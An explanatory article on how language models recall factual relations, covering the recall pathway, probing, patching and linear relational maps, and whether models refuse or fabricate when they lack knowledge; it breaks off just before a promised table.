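# How language models represent factual relations, and whether they refuse when no stable representation exists

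## How a language model answers a factual question or declines to

A language model can answer many factual questions using only its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers describe such a fact as having three parts: a subject (Glenn Gould), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object, also called the attribute (piano). To answer, the model has to get from an internal state for the subject to the object. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have traced much of this process in small open models. They know less about what happens when the process fails and the model either makes up an answer or declines to give one.

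Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked several models what instrument a given person plays. A model should have no trouble answering for Glenn Gould, one of the most famous pianists of his century. Edmund Neupert was a little-known pianist. The slides that accompany a paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, list "piano" among a GPT model's predictions for him. The model may have recalled the fact, or it may have made a reasonable guess, since many musicians play the piano. Busu Bobaka doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues assembled the name from a pool of name parts so that no model could have learned anything about the person.

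A language model can answer a factual question correctly, fabricate an answer or refuse. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a specific answer given without knowledge of the fact. When Lu and colleagues asked for Busu Bobaka's profession, Mistral Small 3, a model with 24 billion parameters, answered that Bobaka was a YouTuber. When they asked the smaller Gemma-7B-IT who Emily Brown's father was, it replied that it had no information. They count any specific answer about an invented subject as a hallucination, even if it is hedged or happens to be true of somebody.

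Refusal here means declining for lack of knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call this knowledge refusal and distinguish it from safety refusal, where the model declines because the request could do harm. Lu and colleagues, however, had a second language model label the answers and told it to count a reply as a refusal if the reply called the information private or only explained the model's safety rules. A model that won't name somebody's father on privacy grounds therefore gets the same label as one that has no information about the person, which matters more for questions about parents than for questions about stars.

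### The recall pathway

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models on which researchers worked out most of what follows. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it:

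h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Each of its several heads takes a weighted mix of the states at its own position and earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, and many researchers treat it as a kind of lookup table. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model always emits the most likely token, it outputs "piano" when that token has the highest probability. A refusal starts the same way, when an opening token such as "Unfortunately" scores higher than every instrument.

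Attention only reaches backwards, so the last token of the subject's name is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. Meng and colleagues found that middle-layer states at this position strongly affect the answer. They proposed that the MLPs there recall stored properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last position in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed this into a three-step account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries for each of GPT-2 and GPT-J.

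A language model starts answering a factual question by enriching its representation of the subject with related information. Geva and colleagues took the hidden state at the subject's last token and decoded it as if it came from the final layer. For Ferruccio Busoni, a pianist and composer, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The early MLPs produce most of this enrichment. When the researchers set the output of early MLPs in GPT-2 to zero, ten layers at a time, the share of such words fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

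Busoni's state contains the piano among many other attributes, so the model needs the relation to select the right one. To find out when the relation reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent. The relation words mattered at earlier layers than the subject did.

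In the upper layers, attention heads then extract the requested attribute. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, the final answer was the top token of at least one attention update to the last position. The heads must do more than copy the subject state, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. Some heads seem to store facts in their weights. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's weights link the subject's tokens to the answer.

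The account fits many cases but not all. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 queries show no extraction by attention, and the MLPs account for some of those. Later studies, which Popovič and Färber (2026) review in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe several mechanisms whose contributions add up. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar route in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing of Meng and colleagues on the smaller model. In Qwen models, however, early attention contributes more than the MLPs do at the subject's last token, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Restoring early attention helped a lot but severing it hardly hurt, and its role became clear only in a harsher test that blocks the module's output outright.

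Most of these models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the details carry over to the largest systems. More importantly for this question, Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers. Their three steps describe how recall succeeds, but not what the last position picks up when the name is Busu Bobaka and the early layers have no facts to add.

### Probing, patching and steering

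Most of the evidence on that question comes from three methods. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off hidden states, such as which relation a prompt expresses (Popovič and Färber) or whether an answer is about to be wrong. If a probe works on fresh examples, the hidden states contain the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The probe is trained separately, with labels that the model never had, and it can rely on any pattern that correlates with the property, including one that no later layer reads. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a related tool, the attribute lens, which decodes the object of a given relation at each layer and can detect an attribute that never reaches the output.

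Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues call their version causal tracing. In a clean run, the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A second run adds noise to the subject tokens, and the model will probably get the answer wrong. A third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the clean run, and the gain in the probability of "Seattle" measures what that state contributes. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

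Patching also shows why information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched states between prompts in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt, for example, asked for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. When the last-position state from the Japan prompt replaced the one in the France prompt, the model typically answered "French" if the swap was in the middle layers and "Japanese" if it was in the late layers. The relation therefore affects the answer at that position in earlier layers than the subject does. Agarwal then used pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. Swapping the state at the subject's token changed the answer 90 to 100 percent of the time in early and middle layers, while swapping it at the last position did so about 2.4 percent of the time.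 A probe on the subject's token could well identify the country from the start, many layers before that information controls the output at the last position.

Even a clear patching result doesn't establish where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights outside the locations such methods identify can change a fact. Geva and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason for their own study.

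Steering changes the hidden state x to x + αd during a run, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. Agarwal computed d by averaging the difference between prompts with the same subject and different relations. Adding it in the middle layers produced the intended change in 62 to 77 percent of cases, compared with at most 1.5 percent for random directions. Ferrando and colleagues steered a model into refusing to answer about a well-known basketball player, using vectors about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Steering this strong shows that a direction can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in ordinary runs. Removing the direction from the model and checking for a change tests this better, and Ferrando and colleagues did that too.

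### Four meanings of "no stable representation"

Having "no stable representation" of a fact can mean at least four things, and whether a model refuses depends on which one applies.

The lack of a stable representation can mean that a relation has no shared linear map. For some relations, a single matrix and offset, called a linear relational embedding, takes the model's internal state for almost any subject to the right object. For others, nobody has found such a map. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for OLMo-3-7B that agreed with the model's own answer 87.5 percent of the time for a country's capital and 7.5 percent of the time for a person's father. A poor map doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only subjects for which the model already gave the correct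 object and still got poor maps for relations such as a company's CEO. A model that refused whenever the map was poor would therefore withhold some answers it could give correctly.

In other cases, the model does not recognise the subject, as with Busu Bobaka. Ferrando and colleagues count a subject as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they exclude the rest. For a subject that is unknown in this sense, refusal is plainly the right output. The right output is less clear for obscure real people. Rohweder and colleagues report that a model confuses little-known actors with other entities that share their last name. In such cases, the model may well have a stable representation of the wrong entity.

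The model may also recognise the subject but lack one fact about it. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one of the models that Lu and colleagues tested answered "Salomon Menuhin", and no publicly known person has that name. The fact may have been absent from the training text, the model may have failed to learn it, or it may be stored in the weights but not retrieved. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) had models list all objects for a subject and relation. A base model, which continues text, scored 0.68, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.57 in its chat format. They attribute the loss to the weights rather than the prompting, although both differed between the two tests. A refusal would be right when a single fact is missing, but a signal that depends only on whether the subject is familiar would favour an answer.

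Finally, the attribute a model produces may change with wording or context. Some changes are correct, such as when the answer depends on a stated year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies such questions in four open models and finds that the year affects the answer by two parallel routes, one through the subject state and one directly to the last position. A representation that gave the same object for every year would be wrong for these questions. Meng and colleagues write on their project page that generalising across contexts is what separates knowing a fact from repeating words by rote. An answer that changes from "piano" to "violin" when the question is merely reworded fails that standard, however high its probability under either wording. Valer and colleagues, cited by Rohweder and colleagues, found that how well a linear map fits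 a relation also varies with phrasing. A refusal would make sense when rewording changes the answer, but the model receives only one wording at a time, so whatever might trigger the refusal has to be present in the hidden states of that single run.

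## How a linear map from subject to attribute is extracted and tested

Treating a relation as a matrix predates the transformer. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying a concept's vector by the matrix gives a vector near that of the related concept. One test problem used the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "add three", with counting starting over after 9. Placing the digits in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, solves it because "add three" becomes a rotation by 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, so the rotation takes it to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Trained on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system found an equivalent arrangement and got the remaining 20 right.

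Paccanaro and Hinton's method adjusts the vectors and the matrices together to maximise the probability of the right concept against all the others. A concept becomes less probable the further it lies from the product of the matrix and the vector. Minimising only the distance between the product and the right answer fails, because the easiest way to do that is to shrink everything to zero.

A matrix returns a vector for any input, even when the question has no answer. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), Paccanaro and Hinton used data from two family trees. Christopher, at the top of one tree, has no father in the data, but the matrix for "father" still maps his vector to another one. They therefore added a "don't know" answer, separate from the linear map. The system gives this answer when the product is too far from every concept's vector. They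 set the distance threshold separately for each relation, using a dozen questions with answers and a dozen without. This early system then handled every possible question about the two trees correctly.

### Deriving the map from the model's own computation

A language model learns its hidden states by predicting text, and nothing in that training asks for relations to be linear. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether some of them come out close to linear anyway. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject state for Davis after some middle layer, and let o be the final-layer state at the end of the prompt, from which the model decodes "trumpet". The layers in between compute a function o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. This function is highly nonlinear, but any smooth function looks almost straight from close up. Near one particular subject state s₀, therefore:

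F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂F/∂s. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes when one coordinate of the subject state changes. Neural network training software routinely computes such derivatives, so W can be computed directly from the model without extra training.

That such an approximation exists for a single subject is no discovery. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further: *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to hold certain terms of the computation fixed for one input and obtain a linear system that reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. But that system is valid only for that input. The interesting claim is that the same W and b also work for Gould and for other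 musicians. To find such a shared map, Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian and the offset for eight subjects of a relation and took the average of each:

W = mean of ∂F/∂s at (sᵢ, cᵢ), and b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − (∂F/∂s)sᵢ]

Each prompt started with the other seven facts as worked examples, which made the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with another plausible word. Eight facts were the most that fit on one graphics card for GPT-J, and the results improved little beyond five.

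Averaging gives the right map only if the nonlinear part of F cancels out across subjects. If two groups of subjects need different maps, the average may fit neither well. Lu and colleagues found a mild case of this in the product-maker relation, where separate maps for cars and for software fitted slightly better than a shared one.

The averaged W also turned out to be too weak. A transformer rescales hidden states to a standard size before it uses them, so the derivatives capture the direction in which the output moves better than the distance. Hernandez and colleagues measured the gap by following the path from one subject state to another and comparing the true change in the output with the change that W predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times larger for an athlete's sport and 4.2 times larger for a country's capital. They corrected for this with a scale factor β, which gives the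 final form of the map:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, they set β to 2.25 for all relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a separate β for each relation to avoid putting some at a disadvantage.

Suppose a toy model has two dimensions instead of thousands, with answer vectors piano (1, 0), trumpet (0, 1) and guitar (−1, 0). A state decodes to the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with it. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and let β = 2 and b = (0.3, 0.1). Gould's subject state is (0.9, 0.1), which maps to 2 × (0.9, 0.1) + (0.3, 0.1) = (2.1, 0.3). The dot products are 2.1 for piano, 0.3 for trumpet and −2.1 for guitar, so the mapped state decodes to piano. Davis's subject state is (0.1, 0.9), which maps to (0.5, 1.9) and decodes to trumpet.

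The offset b adds more to the score for piano than to the score for trumpet here, and β controls how much weight the subject's state has relative to that offset. An obscure trumpeter might have the weaker state (0.1, 0.25). With β = 2 this maps to (0.5, 0.6), which decodes to trumpet. With β = 1 it maps to (0.4, 0.35), which decodes to piano. Without the offset, β would not change the top answer, since it would multiply every score by the same amount.

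A subject state of (0, 0), which contains no information about any instrument, maps to b and also decodes to piano. The formula has no equivalent of the "don't know" answer that Paccanaro and Hinton added.

### Two tests of a map

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first answer token. If D is the model's own decoder, which turns a state into a score for every token, the map is faithful for a subject when D(LRE(s)) and D(F(s, c)) have the same top token. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the word for how often the map's top token is the correct object. If the model gets a subject wrong, a map that reproduces the mistake is faithful only under the first definition. Hernandez and colleagues scored only facts that the model completed correctly, so the two definitions agree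 for their results.

A faithful map could still be a coincidence, in the same way that a probe can read information the model never uses. The causality test therefore runs the map backwards. To make the model say that Davis plays the piano, take the output state o for Davis and the output state o′ for a pianist, and ask what change to the subject state would turn one into the other:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

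The test adds Δs to Davis's state partway through a run of the full model and counts a success only if "piano" becomes the top prediction. A strict derivation would also divide by β. In the toy example, that gives Δs = ½ × [(2.1, 0.3) − (0.5, 1.9)] = (0.8, −0.8), which moves Davis from (0.1, 0.9) to Gould's (0.9, 0.1). Hernandez and colleagues left out the division because larger edits worked better. Without it, the toy edit overshoots to (1.7, −0.7), which still decodes to "piano". Success in this test is therefore good evidence that the map gives the right direction for the edit, but weaker evidence that it gives the right distance.

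Inverting W also needs care, because the inverse enlarges what W shrinks. If W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, W⁻¹ enlarges any noise along that direction a hundredfold. To avoid this, Hernandez and colleagues used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which keeps only the directions that W stretches most. Edits became more successful as the number of directions kept rose to about 256, and less successful beyond that. Faithfulness, which needs no inverse, stayed level. They chose the number separately for each relation, from 17 for the gender of a first name to 243 for antonyms.

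For comparison, they also replaced Davis's state with the pianist's, which sets an upper limit on what any such edit could achieve. The edits came close to this limit across layers for the relations they plotted. Two cruder substitutions, which put a vector for the answer itself in the subject's place, gave different results, so the edit probably doesn't work by writing "piano" directly into the subject's position.

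### What the tests found

The main experiments, from 2023, used GPT-J and 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts in total. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, and the others cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (the past tense of a verb) and stereotypes (the gender people associate with an occupation). GPT-J completed about half of the facts correctly, and the researchers included only those in the evaluation. For each relation, they repeated the procedure 24 times with different sets of eight examples.

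The maps were over 60 percent faithful for almost half of the relations. Some examples from Hernandez and colleagues show how wide the range is:

| Relation | Layer of the subject state | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Largest city of a country | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Capital of a country | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Sport of an athlete | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
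| University of a person | 4 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Instrument of a musician | 9 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Headquarters of a company | 6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Father of a person | 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CEO of a company | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The relations rank in a similar order in the two other models that Hernandez and colleagues tested. GPT-J's ranking correlates with GPT-2 XL's at 0.85 and with LLaMA-13B's at 0.71, and the rankings of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B correlate at 0.58.

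The maps need the enrichment that early layers provide. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same method to the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was low. The maps did about as well as before when the subject states came from text containing only the subject's name. The model apparently puts the attribute into the subject state even when the text doesn't ask for it, which fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with faithfulness between 84 and 87 percent for four ways of asking for a capital. However, Hernandez and colleagues tested rewording on only four relations, and Valer and colleagues found that phrasing does affect the fit.

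The faithfulness score can make a map look better than it is, because it rewards a map that always gives the same common answer, as long as the model gives that answer often too. When Hernandez and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the subject from the formula and leaves only b, average faithfulness across relations was still 17 percent, compared with 59 percent at β = 2.25. Lu and colleagues measured the same effect directly in four newer models. Always giving a relation's most frequent answer matched the model's output about 20 percent of the time, while their fitted maps matched it 53 to 56 percent of the time. So most of the score comes from the subject, but a score of 20 or 30 percent for a single relation means little unless we know how often the most common answer occurs. The problem is worse early in training, when a model predicts the same token for almost everything, and *On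 Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* prefers causality to faithfulness for that reason.

The other weakness is that both tests check only the first token of the answer. The dataset contains 69 universities, but GPT-J's tokenizer gives them only 37 different first tokens, because so many names start with "University of". A map that picks the wrong one of these universities still counts as correct, so the 64 percent for universities is probably too high. The 968 fathers have only 400 different first tokens, so the 7 percent for fathers may also be too high. In LLaMA-13B, the birth years of presidents all begin with the token "1", so Hernandez and colleagues had to drop that relation for the model.

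Across relations, faithfulness and causality have a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, with similar values in the other two models. This is the main evidence that the maps describe a computation the model performs. But the researchers chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximize causality, and chose β to make the two scores agree. The correlation falls to 0.58 with β = 1, and to 0.74 with the layer and rank chosen for faithfulness. The researchers also made these choices on the same subjects they scored. Rohweder and colleagues, who followed this procedure for 28 of the relations on the newer OLMo-3-7B, warn that the resulting faithfulness is an in-sample estimate, so it might be lower on subjects not used to make these choices.

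Causality is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation, averaging 81 percent against 59 percent. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that a rough map is still good enough for editing, but editing may also be the easier test. The faithfulness test replaces most of the network with the map, whereas after an edit the full network still does the remaining computation and only has to end up on the right side of a boundary. This may explain how the map gets a direction right often enough for 28 percent causality on fathers, a relation in which it almost never produces the name by itself.

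### The layer at which the map stops working

The map's faithfulness depends heavily on the layer that supplies the subject state. For an athlete's sport, the map works on GPT-J's subject states from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a hidden state both holds information about the current word and helps predict the next one. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after "Messi" is "plays". Information about football does little to help predict that word, so late layers at that position may overwrite it.

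They checked this by removing the words for the relation, so that the prompt became a list of names and sports: "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi". With the sport now the next word after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the late layers instead of falling. This supports their explanation, since the same layers keep the attribute when it is needed to predict the next word.

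Causality declines at an earlier layer than faithfulness. A model passes information about the subject to later positions at many layers, and an edit at layer 15 can't change what attention has already copied at layers 1 to 14. Later edits therefore leave more information about the original subject in place. Replacing the whole subject state with another subject's fails at similar layers, so the decline comes from editing only one position at one layer and is weak evidence about the quality of the map.

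### Reading an attribute that the model does not output

The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues applies a relation's map to any hidden state and decodes the result into a guess for that relation's attribute. The older logit lens decodes the hidden state directly, which gives the model's current guess for the next token. For the text "Bill Bradley was a", the sports lens gives basketball and the university lens gives Princeton. Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton, but the text mentions neither.

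The lens is most useful when a model outputs something false that it has the information to correct. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then start the same sentence a third time. Another 11,891 state the falsehood once and add an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J had completed all of these facts correctly without the bait. With it, the right object was almost never the top prediction:

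| Prompt | Right object first, model output | Right object first, attribute lens | In top three, model output | In top three, attribute lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens read the subject state at the last mention of England, while the model's output comes from the last position in the prompt. So the bait mostly changed the processing at the end of the prompt and left the representation of England largely unchanged.

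The experiment provides less evidence about ignorance, because the model knew every fact in it. The lens always gives some token as its top answer, so for the state of an invented musician it would return an instrument, or at least a word, just as the toy map returns "piano" for a state of (0, 0). A low probability for the top token might be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, but the test with the baited prompts didn't include any unknown facts on which to check this.

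### Ridge regression and delta-cos

The Jacobian method is slow, taking about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer according to *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026). Its results are also sensitive to the choice of β. A simpler alternative is to collect pairs of subject and object states and use regression to fit the matrix that best maps the subject states to the object states.

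Hernandez and colleagues tried regression as a baseline and it did worse than the Jacobian. But they gave it only eight examples, which is a severe handicap. An example gives the regression one input and one output, while the Jacobian at the same example gives a whole matrix of derivatives. Lu and colleagues had more data, using three quarters of the pairs for each relation to fit the map and the rest to test it. Even so, every relation had fewer pairs than the hidden state has dimensions, so infinitely many matrices fit the training pairs perfectly. They used ridge regression, which settles the matter by penalising large entries in W:

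minimise Σ ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖², with λ = 1

Ridge regression reduced the error on new pairs by 62 to 84 percent, depending on the model, compared with the smallest matrix that fits the training pairs exactly. It also ranked relations more consistently across different splits of the data.

They also used different hidden states from Hernandez and colleagues. They ran the model on a question followed by its correct answer, then averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the subject's name in a middle layer and over all tokens of the answer in a late layer. Their o therefore represents the word "piano" after the model has processed it, whereas in the Jacobian method o is the state from which the model is about to produce the word.

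They score a map by delta-cos, the average improvement in cosine similarity on the pairs they held back:

Δcos = mean of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)], where ô = Ws + b

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Delta-cos measures how much closer the map brings the subject state to the direction of the correct object. Unlike faithfulness, which depends on the answer's first token, delta-cos uses the whole answer.

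Delta-cos measures improvement, so it also depends on the starting point. In the toy example, both musicians' vectors already point almost exactly at their instruments. If the answer vectors serve as the objects, the map slightly lowers the cosines, and delta-cos is about −0.02 even though every answer is right. If the subject states' coordinates were swapped, with Gould at (0.1, 0.9) and Davis at (0.9, 0.1), and W swapped them back, the outputs would be the same but delta-cos would be about 0.87. This is less of a problem in real models, since subjects and objects come from different layers and usually start far apart.

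A high delta-cos doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Lu and colleagues list values of 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.92 for the constellation of a star, but also 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's CEO. The last two scores are fairly high, yet the GPT-J maps for those relations named the right person only 6 or 7 percent of the time. The models differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a map can probably get a good part of its score by moving a subject's state into the region where people's names lie, even if it doesn't reach the right name.

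The two measures still rank relations in much the same way. Lu and colleagues computed a version of faithfulness for 28 relations, using maps they fitted to the state just before the answer, and its correlation with delta-cos was between 0.86 and 0.90 in all four models. Delta-cos is therefore a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness for comparing how linear different relations are, and they use it this way to predict fabrication. But delta-cos has no counterpart to the causality test. Lu and colleagues didn't edit hidden states with their maps, and they note that showing a mechanism would require patching or steering.

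### Translations and bilinear maps

A relation could also be a translation, which is simpler and adds the same fixed vector to every subject state, as in the word arithmetic where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This is the linear map with W set to the identity, so the researcher only has to average o − s over a few examples. Hernandez and colleagues found it less faithful than the full map.

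In the toy example, adding b = (0.3, 0.1) gives the right instrument for both Gould at (0.9, 0.1) and Davis at (0.1, 0.9). If their coordinates are swapped, no fixed vector works for both. Moving Gould from (0.1, 0.9) to the piano requires raising the first coordinate by at least 0.8 more than the second, while moving Davis from (0.9, 0.1) to the trumpet requires raising the second by at least 0.8 more than the first. A translation shifts every subject by the same vector and can't rotate them, so it fails on any relation for which the model stores the attribute along different directions in the subject state and in the output.

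*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in GPT-J and Llama-7B, multiplying by the mean Jacobian alone, without the offset, handles changes of word form nearly as well as the full map does. Hernandez and colleagues had concluded from their average results that a good map needs both the matrix and the offset. The offset may matter less in grammar, where the answer is mostly a variation on the subject, than in factual relations with a few common answers.

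Other methods fit more flexible functions. *TensorLens* (2026) expresses the model's processing of a sentence as a tensor, a table of numbers with more than two dimensions, and averages it over examples of a relation. On new subject-object pairs, this average matched the full model's output more closely than earlier linear methods did. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* trains a probe for each relation and finds linear structure in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 that the Jacobian map misses, so a low score for the Jacobian map does not prove that a relation is nonlinear. But a probe may detect a pattern that the model does not use, while the Jacobian at least comes from the computation that leads to the answer.

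A bilinear map treats a relation as a score for pairs. Its matrix M takes a subject state s and an object state o and returns a single number:

f(s, o) = sᵀMo

Like a linear map, a bilinear map multiplies s by a matrix M to get a vector, but it then takes that vector's dot product with o to produce a score. The score should be near 1 if the fact is true and near 0 if it is false. A linear map predicts the state from which the model produces an answer, whereas a bilinear map compares two entities within the same layer. This makes it possible to reverse a relation, so if M represents "husband", its transpose should represent "wife". Multiplying the matrices of several relations should also chain them together.

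Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, compared linear, translation and bilinear maps. They used models of about 206 million parameters, trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data omitted who the fathers and mothers were, so the models had to infer this from facts about sons, daughters and spouses. Only some training runs produced models that could. In a successful model, the bilinear map identified the right relative more than 95 percent of the time in the middle layers. The linear and translation maps stayed near or below 33 percent, the score expected from recognising the family and guessing among three candidates. Transposes and products of the bilinear map's matrices also worked. In a model that had failed to learn the inference, none of the three maps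 did well.

A model can therefore have an orderly representation of family relations that the Jacobian map fails to detect. It is unclear whether this explains why father and mother are among the relations on which the map does worst in GPT-J, because Kim and colleagues trained on clean synthetic data in which every family has the same structure. They haven't checked whether large pretrained models store facts about real families this way.

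## Why some relations fit a linear map and others do not

In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues' linear maps were 87.5 percent faithful for a country's capital but only 7.5 percent for a person's father. The dataset has only 24 countries for the capital relation, so that figure is rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap could come from the relations themselves, from how the model represents the subjects, or from how often the training text mentions the facts.

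Some relations fit a linear map poorly even when the model answers correctly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies when Hernandez and colleagues prompted it, but no linear method they tried matched more than 6 percent of those answers. Using a different layer or different example companies didn't help. They concluded that the model finds CEOs in some nonlinear way. The relations that behaved most like this one were those whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers tentatively suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

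A good linear fit doesn't show that a model knows the right answers either, because linearity describes how the model gets from a subject to an answer, whether or not the answer is true. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether sentences express an opinion or a fact. The model did slightly worse than a rule that always gives the more common label, but a linear probe on the sentence alone could still predict most of its answers, including wrong ones.

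### How often the training text mentions a fact

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compares the causality score of each relation's map with counts from the model's training text. Causality has a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, which is how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Good maps appeared consistently above roughly 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 co-occurrences, depending on the model. The link also held in copies of the models saved early in training.

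This makes sense given how recall works. If "Paris" often appears near "France", a model will predict later words better by adding information about Paris to its state for France. But the evidence is correlational, and frequency doesn't account for every relation. For a star's constellation, the same paper reports 84 percent accuracy but only 44 percent causality.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.46 for subject-object co-occurrence, 0.57 for object frequency and 0.14 for subject frequency. Their counts are fairly crude, because they included any document that contains both names anywhere and did not allow for alternative names. They also measured faithfulness rather than causality. These differences may explain the lower correlations, but the result still makes it less certain that co-occurrence is the frequency that matters.

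A small comparison within one relation also suggests that frequency affects the fit. Rohweder and colleagues tested a map for capitals, which otherwise fits that relation well, on 22 countries for which the model itself gave the right answer. The map was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. It sometimes gave the country's own name, as for Kazakhstan, or a famous city associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

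### Predicting linearity without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linearity depends mostly on what the subject state contains before anyone asks a question. To test this, they built the entity lens, a tool that reads out what a model associates with a subject in general.

Take Russia as the subject. The researchers put it into the neutral prompt "Russia is known for" and take the subject state sₑ after layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B. They do the same for several other countries, which gives reference states sᵢ. At each reference state they take the Jacobian Jᵢ, as for a relation's map but with the neutral prompt. They then multiply each Jacobian by the difference between Russia and that reference country and average the results:

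lens(e) = mean of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

The model's decoder turns this average into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the reference countries removes what they share with Russia, so words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" should rank above "Europe".

In a separate run, the researchers ask the actual question after eight worked examples and record the model's answer. They then look up this answer's position in the lens's ranking. The score for a relation is the negative median of log₁₀(rank) over its subjects, so a higher score means the answers rank nearer the top. The relation affects which token they look up but not the ranking itself.

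The table shows some of their results, with the scores converted back into ranks:

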